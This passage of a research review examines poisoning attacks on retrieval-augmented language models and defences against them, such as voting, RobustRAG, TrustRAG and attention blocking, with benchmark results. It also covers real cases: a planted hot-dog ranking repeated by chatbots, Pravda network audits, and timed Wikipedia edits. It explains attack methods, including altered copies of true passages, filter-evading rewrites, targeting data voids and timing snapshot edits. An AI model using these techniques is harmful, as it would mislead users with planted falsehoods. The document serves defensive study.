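Much of the accuracy also came from Llama's own knowledge. Without any search, it correctly answered 81% of the same questions from Natural Questions, 82% from MS-MARCO and 56% from HotpotQA. With the defence and five planted passages, the heaviest attack, it scored 77%, 80% and 57%, about as well as when it ignored the corpus. The defence did better when all the planted passages came from one type of attack, scoring 85% to 87% on Natural Questions. But a language model can't rely on its own knowledge to answer questions about a private document.

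Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. *ShieldRAG* discards passages that match the question's words unusually well or badly, so the attacker had GPT-4o rewrite the planted passages to fall within the accepted range. With up to ten rewrites per question, the attack success rate on HotpotQA rose from 20% to 27%. An altered copy would rarely need rewriting, because it matches the question about as well as a true passage.

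### Answering from passages separately

A reader that receives all the passages at once may let one false passage dominate. Yikang Pan and colleagues, in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, therefore divided the retrieved passages into groups, obtained an answer from each group and took the most common one. If the k groups give answers a₁ to aₖ, the system returns the answer a that maximises

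Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The bracketed term is 1 if group i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. With revised passages in the corpus, voting raised exact match from 27.33 to 30.67, compared with 37.13 on the clean corpus. It raised exact match from 30.07 to 33.33 with supporting articles and from 23.67 to 29.00 with restatements. In each case the defence recovered between a third and a half of the loss, but the reader has to answer the question once per group, so computation rises with the number of groups.

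RobustRAG develops this idea into a system with a mathematical guarantee. The reader processes each passage separately, and the system then combines either keywords from the answers or the model's predictions for the next word. The guarantee sets a calculable upper bound on the damage that a limited number of false passages can do, whatever they contain.

A plain vote shows the principle. Suppose that c of the passages retrieved from the clean corpus lead the reader to the right answer. An attacker then gets m false passages into the results. In the worst case, they all support the same false answer and each displaces a passage that supported the right one. The right answer is certain to win if

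c − m > m, or m < c/2

The table applies this rule to a system that retrieves ten passages.

| Passages supporting the right answer before the attack | False passages the vote is certain to withstand | Vote in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 5 to 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 to 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 | – |

If nine passages support Levi's Stadium, an attacker needs at least five false ones to change the result, however persuasive they are. But if only the original paragraph names the venue, two altered copies outvote it, even if they displace only irrelevant passages. The other seven passages do not answer the question, so they do not affect the vote.

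Most of the Natural Questions queries that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked had fewer than three relevant texts. When a query has only two, the rule does not guarantee the right answer against even one false passage.

The vote also treats every passage as independent evidence, although one person may have made all the copies, so it works better against untargeted pollution than against targeted attacks. Suppose the top five passages are the original paragraph and four altered copies. If a program edited the copies at random and each had a 25% chance of a changed answer, at least three of the five passages would still support the true answer in 95% of cases. If an attacker put the same false answer in every copy, that answer would win by four votes to one. Counting near-identical passages as a single vote would remove the advantage of making several copies, but the original would be grouped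 with them, and the system would still have to choose between their answers.

Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG with increasing numbers of planted passages. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate, as percentages, for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with their mixture of attacks. The system retrieved five passages.

| Planted passages per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG | *ShieldRAG* |
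|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 79 | 56 | 76 | 87 |
| 1 | 61 / 22 | 50 / 15 | 78 / 3 | 84 / 3 |
| 2 | 54 / 32 | 43 / 30 | 79 / 4 | 83 / 3 |
| 3 | 47 / 41 | 39 / 40 | 76 / 7 | 85 / 5 |
| 5 | 30 / 64 | 29 / 58 | 68 / 13 | 77 / 5 |

RobustRAG lowered the attack success rate noticeably with one planted passage but hardly at all with two or three. It also answered fewer questions correctly than the undefended system at every level of attack, because the defence had already lowered accuracy by 23 points without any attack. A certificate that limits the effect of an attack is of little use if the defence lowers accuracy more than the attack does.

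Pathmanathan and colleagues criticise such methods for assuming that each relevant passage is enough to answer the question alone, that the retriever returns many such passages, and that the operator has the resources to run the language model separately on each. The first assumption fails on HotpotQA, because its questions require facts from several documents. With GPT-4o as the reader and no attack, RobustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA was 43%, compared with 81% for the ordinary system.

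TrustRAG and *ShieldRAG* performed much better in this test, but both also use the model's own knowledge, which was enough to answer most of these questions.

ReliabilityRAG, which Tran and colleagues describe in their survey, looks for a majority of passages that are consistent with one another and takes the reliability of their sources into account. Altered copies with the same false answer are consistent, so consistency alone would favour them once they outnumber the true passages. Source reliability could help if the copies are on an unknown website and the original is on a trusted one, but it would help much less if the attacker had edited the trusted site.

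### Blocking attention between passages

Running the reader once for each passage takes a lot of compute and prevents it from combining facts from different passages. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) introduces SDAG, which keeps all the passages in one input but restricts attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier words to process the current one. Normally, a word in the third passage can draw on words in the first two. Under SDAG, each word in a passage can draw only on that passage and the opening instructions. The question and the answer come after the passages and can still draw on all of them.

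The change is a different attention mask, a table A that determines which positions can affect which. Position r can use position c only if A(r, c) is 1, which requires c to be no later than r and at least one of these conditions to hold:

- c is in the opening instructions;
- r is in the question or the answer;
- r and c are in the same passage.

The model needs no further training. The researchers tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, placing texts made with *PoisonedRAG* directly among the retrieved passages. The table shows accuracy and attack success rate, as percentages, for Llama 8B.

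| Dataset | False passages | Ordinary attention | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 of 5 | 33 / 41 | 37 / 17 |
| Natural Questions | 2 of 5 | 25 / 52 | 23 / 39 |
| Natural Questions | 3 of 10 | 20 / 55 | 20 / 43 |
| HotpotQA | 1 of 5 | 15 / 68 | 23 / 41 |
| HotpotQA | 2 of 5 | 11 / 77 | 13 / 63 |
| HotpotQA | 3 of 10 | 7 / 82 | 10 / 67 |

Against one false passage, the method cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions by more than half but raised accuracy by only four points. The system often replaced the attacker's answer with another wrong one. The method protected less well against several false passages, as one would expect, since the final answer can still draw on all of them.

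Dekel and colleagues argue that ordinary attention lets a false passage distort how the model processes the true ones. In a separate test, the model was less likely to produce the right answer from the true passages under ordinary attention, so this may be part of the explanation. But it does not easily explain the results for a single false passage. That passage came after the true ones, closest to the question, and the model processes each passage using only the text up to that point, so the false passage could not have affected how it processed the true ones. Perhaps the false passage is less convincing when the model processes it without the true ones as context.

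RAGDefender, a filter that uses similarities between passages, had the opposite weakness, because it needs at least two false passages that resemble each other. With five passages from Natural Questions, it reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 33% when one was false, and from 52% to 19% when two were. Adding SDAG reduced the rate further, to 17% with one false passage and 16% with two.

False passages succeeded more often when they were similar to the true ones. Dekel and colleagues made five false texts for each question and used vectors to choose either the one closest to the average of the true passages or the one farthest from it. With attention blocked, the closest texts succeeded for 23% of questions with Llama, compared with 15% for the farthest. The rates were 31% and 22% with Qwen, and 33% and 23% with Mistral. An altered copy is almost identical to a true passage, so blocking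 attention may protect less against it than the main results suggest.

The operator also needs control over the model's attention, which companies that sell online access to their models do not normally give. Blocking attention lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but a short period of extra training removed this loss.

### Counting the errors that a defence adds

A defence can prevent one wrong answer and cause another. To measure both effects, Dahal and Xiong obtained four replies to each question: with and without planted passages, and with and without the defence. Everything else stayed the same. If P is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's answer and J is the share where it adds it, the net benefit is

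N = P − J

The tests used 100 questions from each of two datasets, with Llama 3 8B as the reader and five retrieved passages. They covered TrustRAG and a keyword-based version of RobustRAG, along with a prompt that warned the model about unreliable evidence. The defences were adapted to share one interface, so the results may not match those of the original systems.

On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the target answer from 20 replies and added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 out of 100. This unchanged total understates the defence's effect, because the counts come from string matching and 14 of the 20 added mentions, as noted earlier, questioned or rejected the target answer. The researchers confirmed 16 of the 20 removals as genuine.

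Each table cell gives the string-matching count, then the number of replies that the GPT-4o-mini judge marked as endorsing the target answer, both out of 100.

| Dataset and planted passages | No defence | Keyword aggregation | Warning prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 60 / 35 | 60 / 34 | 72 / 61 | 60 / 11 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 96 / 77 | 91 / 58 | 94 / 76 | 32 / 9 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | 64 / 42 | 42 / 20 | 70 / 55 | 46 / 7 |
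| Natural Questions, 5 | 92 / 59 | 82 / 47 | 92 / 65 | 14 / 2 |

TrustRAG left the fewest endorsements of the false answer in all four tests. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, it reduced endorsements from 35 to 11. The judge was unsure about another ten of its replies, but even if all ten had endorsed the false answer, the total would have been 21. In a blind check of 100 replies, human readers agreed with 64 of the 69 definite judgements about endorsement.

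The warning prompt increased endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The evaluation includes no explanation for this, but a general warning does not identify the false passage and may lead the model to reject the true one. Yikang Pan and colleagues had found mixed results with GPT-3.5. Their warning raised exact match from 30.07 to 32.53 with supporting articles, lowered it from 27.33 to 25.47 with revised passages, and made no difference with restatements. The instructions that helped search agents in *DRNOISE* were much more specific about which documents to distrust.

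Earlier comparisons that relied on string matching may therefore have ranked defences wrongly. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, string matching counts 42 target answers for keyword aggregation and 46 for TrustRAG, which makes keyword aggregation look slightly better. By endorsements it is clearly worse, with 20 against TrustRAG's 7. String matching is particularly unfair to defences that make a model discuss conflicting evidence. It can also understate harm. For the warning prompt on HotpotQA, it showed an increase of 12, while the judge found 26.

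Some of the earlier results are less doubtful than others. Dekel and colleagues used string matching for their main results but found the same pattern with a language model as judge, and Wei and colleagues used a judge throughout. Weller and colleagues measured correct answers by exact match, so a response that rejected the false answer could not count as a successful attack.

Small technical choices can also have large effects. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program saved only the first line of each reply from keyword aggregation. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, this reduced the recorded number of target answers from 60 to 23, so the defence seemed to work very well.

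It is unclear how many correct answers TrustRAG loses. On 200 HotpotQA questions without planted passages, the judge could not decide whether 147 of TrustRAG's replies were correct, and on Natural Questions the figure was 139 of 200. The replies were often long explanations, with a median length of about 170 words. If some of them avoided giving a clear answer, the defence stopped the attacker's chosen falsehood but left the user without the information they asked for.

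## Reports from deployed systems

Researchers staged all of the attacks described so far. Public chatbots and search engines draw on pages that anyone can publish, and journalists and auditors have found planted claims in their answers. The documented cases involve either new pages written for a question the publisher expected or propaganda published in bulk. As of December 2026, none seems to involve a copy of a true passage with only the answer changed. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, because such a copy would look like an ordinary page with a mistake.

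### A hot dog contest that never took place

In early 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. The page ranked him first, with 7.5 hot dogs eaten at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event that does not exist. The other contestants were invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to appear.

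Germain then asked AI systems which technology journalists were best at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were repeating his ranking almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Claude may have distrusted the page or not found it yet, and an outside tester cannot tell which. Some answers mentioned that the ranking might be a joke, so Germain added a line denying that it was satire. Futurism reports that this seemed to work.

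The cause is unusually clear in this case. Germain invented the contest, so its details must have come from his page. But the question was also extremely easy to corrupt, because almost nobody had ever searched for the subject and no true page about it existed. The systems were in much the same position as the models in the PopQA reading test, which were given only one false sentence. Germain's test is therefore weak evidence about how easily someone could corrupt the answer to a question such as where Super Bowl 50 took place.

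Germain described a second test in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had published a page about fictional traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping. During the interview, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI Overview named two of the officers. The false answer evidently did not depend on Germain's own account or search history.

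Another attempt, by Business Insider reporter Katie Notopoulos, failed. She published a page that put her first in a later contest, but the chatbot she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that other pages, including his own BBC article, had strengthened his claim by repeating it, even though the article said it was false. People rarely have a reason to report a planted page that had no effect, so a success rate cannot be calculated from published successes.

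Germain told Scientific American that Google and OpenAI had said they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent ones were known for it. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When asked for real information, it mentioned Germain's claim and called it fake. The companies may have corrected these answers directly, or the news coverage may have given their systems true passages to find. If the coverage led to the corrections, a planted answer that nobody writes about could last much longer.

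### Companies that recommend themselves

Businesses use the same method to sell things. Gizmodo lists several of Germain's examples, including AI answers that falsely described a brand of cannabis gummies as "free from side effects". For the searches "best hair transplant clinics in Turkey" and "the best gold IRA companies" (firms that offer US retirement accounts holding gold), the answers came from press releases promoting companies that ranked highly in them. These cases count as targeted because the publisher knows roughly what people will ask and which answer it wants. However, a question about the best clinic has no accepted answer, so it is harder to show that the system got it wrong.

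In May 2026, Google changed its written definition of spam, which had covered attempts to deceive users or to push content up the search rankings. According to Search Engine Land, the new version adds attempts to manipulate AI-generated responses. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, dates the change to 15 May and notes that it introduced no new rules. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google also described the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

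An older part of Google's policy forbids taking content from other sites and changing it "only slightly" to manipulate rankings. A website full of Wikipedia paragraphs with altered answers would probably break this rule, but Google would still have to notice it. A single altered paragraph on an otherwise legitimate site would be much harder to spot.

Lily Ray, the search consultant who had given Germain the tip for his story, studied lists in which a company ranks itself first. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* that citations of such lists in AI Overviews had since fallen by 38%. The fall could be due to enforcement or to some other change in Google's ranking.

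Ray also found that 83% of the AI answers that used these lists left out the company that had published them. In *PoisonedRAG*'s terms, the lists met the retrieval condition but usually failed the generation condition. This is one of the few figures for how often such pages fail on a real product. However, an answer that uses a list of competing brands can easily name a rival from the same page, while a page that states a single date or place offers no alternative.

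### Two audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Its publishers cannot know which questions people will ask, so it is closer to untargeted pollution than to a targeted attack. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, put similar questions to chatbots that April and found a rate of only 5%.

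| | NewsGuard | *LLMs grooming or data voids?* |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Basis of the questions | 15 false claims that the network had spread | 13 prompts about false claims, some narrow and some widely debunked |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Citations of Pravda sites | 7 of the 10 chatbots cited them | 8% of answers cited them |

The details of NewsGuard's sample come from a copy of its text in the AI Incident Database, and the number of chatbots that cited Pravda articles comes from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news outlet.

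The academic researchers entered 13 prompts 32 times each, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report. Another five closely followed very specific claims in Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The remaining three concerned broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked.

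| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| From NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Specific claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

The choice of questions affects the result. Without the three broad claims, the share of answers citing a Pravda site would have been 10.6% instead of 8.2%. But this choice alone cannot explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from NewsGuard's five prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been only 13%.

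Some of the remaining gap may come from how each audit counted answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for classing some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim. String matching caused similar errors in the tests of defences. The two audits also tested different chatbots, and the five prompts borrowed from NewsGuard may have been easier for chatbots to handle than the rest of its set.

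Both figures measure only what happens when a question is about a falsified fact, not how often ordinary users encounter these claims. The auditors wrote each question to match a known falsehood, whereas untargeted pollution often misses the facts that users ask about.

The source of the false answers is also uncertain. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21, while nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Microsoft's Copilot. The other false answers could have come from different websites, the models' training data or guessing. The researchers could not rule out guessing but considered it unlikely to be the main cause, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses.

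The study attributes the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reputable sources have published little, rather than to successful manipulation by Russia. The researchers reasoned that if the network had succeeded in "grooming" the models, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of prompts, not only obscure ones.

This is a reasonable test of whether propaganda has influenced a model's general knowledge, but a poor one for detecting pages deliberately planted in a corpus. A retriever returns a page only for questions that match it, and a planted page has the least competition on an obscure subject. The pattern would look the same whether someone had planted the pages to influence chatbots or had published them for human readers. The researchers mention that people can create data voids artificially. Their explanation agrees with the earlier finding that questions with little true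 evidence are easier to corrupt, and a targeted attacker can choose such a question.

Of the 30 chatbot answers that cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to known disinformation. The others presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports", which left the user without the true answer.

False claims can also reach chatbots through more respectable sources, such as Wikipedia. DFRLab, a research group that studies online disinformation, found in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, which may have let material from sanctioned Russian outlets back into Wikipedia. It also found the network's content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. A filter that blocks Pravda sites would not remove a claim that a Wikipedia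 editor had copied from one of them.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Research systems such as DrQA search a downloaded snapshot of Wikipedia. An attacker's false answer needs to stay on the live site only until Wikipedia's software saves the article for that snapshot. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how feasible this was for training data, but the same snapshots can also serve as a search corpus.

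At the time, each snapshot of English Wikipedia began on the 1st or 20th of the month and saved the articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. The public list of edits shows which changes each snapshot included, so the researchers could work out roughly when it had reached each article. They used these times to predict when the next snapshot would reach the same article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also found that about 35% of reversals of bad edits took more than 30 minutes.

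An attack fails if the edit comes after the software has saved the article, or so early that somebody reverses it first. For a set D of articles, the share of edits that survive is

(1/|D|) × Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) × 1[edit i is in time]

where pᵢ is the probability that an editor reverses the edit before the software saves article i. With the best timing, this came to 6.5%, the estimate that Zou and colleagues cite. The researchers made no edits themselves, so the figure is a calculation and not a trial. They expected that limits on rapid editing and bans on users would keep anyone from corrupting that much of Wikipedia.

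Those obstacles matter less to someone who wants to change only a few answers, because they could choose rarely edited articles or try again after an edit is reversed. The estimated share was higher than in English in 22 of the 35 other languages that Carlini and colleagues studied, and reached 25.3% in one. An edit also replaces the true text in the snapshot, so it could do more damage than the attacks in the corpus experiments, which left the original paragraph in place.

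The estimate is based on edits that somebody reversed, but some falsehoods go unnoticed for years. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, describe the "Zhemao hoaxes", in which one editor of Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade, until 2022. A plausible change to a date or a place may last longer than obvious vandalism, which editors often act on within minutes.

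Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia researchers about the weakness and suggested saving articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors corrected it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits reversed in time from 50% to 90%.

In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped producing Wikipedia's mid-month snapshot and introduced a new export system (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026). An attacker now has one chance a month instead of two to get a false edit into a snapshot, but an edit that gets in stays in the newest copy for longer. The Foundation recommended the new files for their stability, and its discussion of the change does not mention timed edits, so it is unclear whether the new system is still vulnerable to them.

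Companies that pay for Wikipedia data can get "credibility signals", which describe the context of an edit much as an experienced editor would see it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that these are neither filters nor judgements of accuracy, so a company would have to decide for itself which edits to distrust.

### Pages that anyone can edit

Systems that search the live web don't depend on snapshots, and Germain's test shows that a new page on a little-known site can reach them within a day. On a subject with more competition, an attacker might have more success adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang and colleagues measured how often research agents rely on pages the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They used 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, restaurants and antivirus software.

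Such pages made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses that three open-source agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in reports from Gemini Deep Research. The same pages also recurred across questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker who knows only the topic can therefore find a page that agents will probably retrieve for many differently worded questions.

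After Zhang and colleagues released an early version of their paper, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already attempting this kind of manipulation, and at least one forum changed its moderation practices. The moderators' accounts do not show how many posts survived or whether any changed an answer. In the researchers' simulation, text added to a single page led an agent to recommend a nonexistent compound for 10% of 460 supplement questions.

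An outsider who finds a false answer drawn from a public page usually has to guess whether the source was an attack, a joke or an honest mistake. Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Germain could trace his false answer because he had written the page himself.

Controlled tests could measure how often planted text changes the answers of commercial systems, but they are hard to run responsibly. Zhang and colleagues could intercept open-source agents' search results and insert false text without changing the web. To test OpenAI's and Google's research agents, they would have had to publish the false text where anyone could find it. They considered this unethical and did not run the test.
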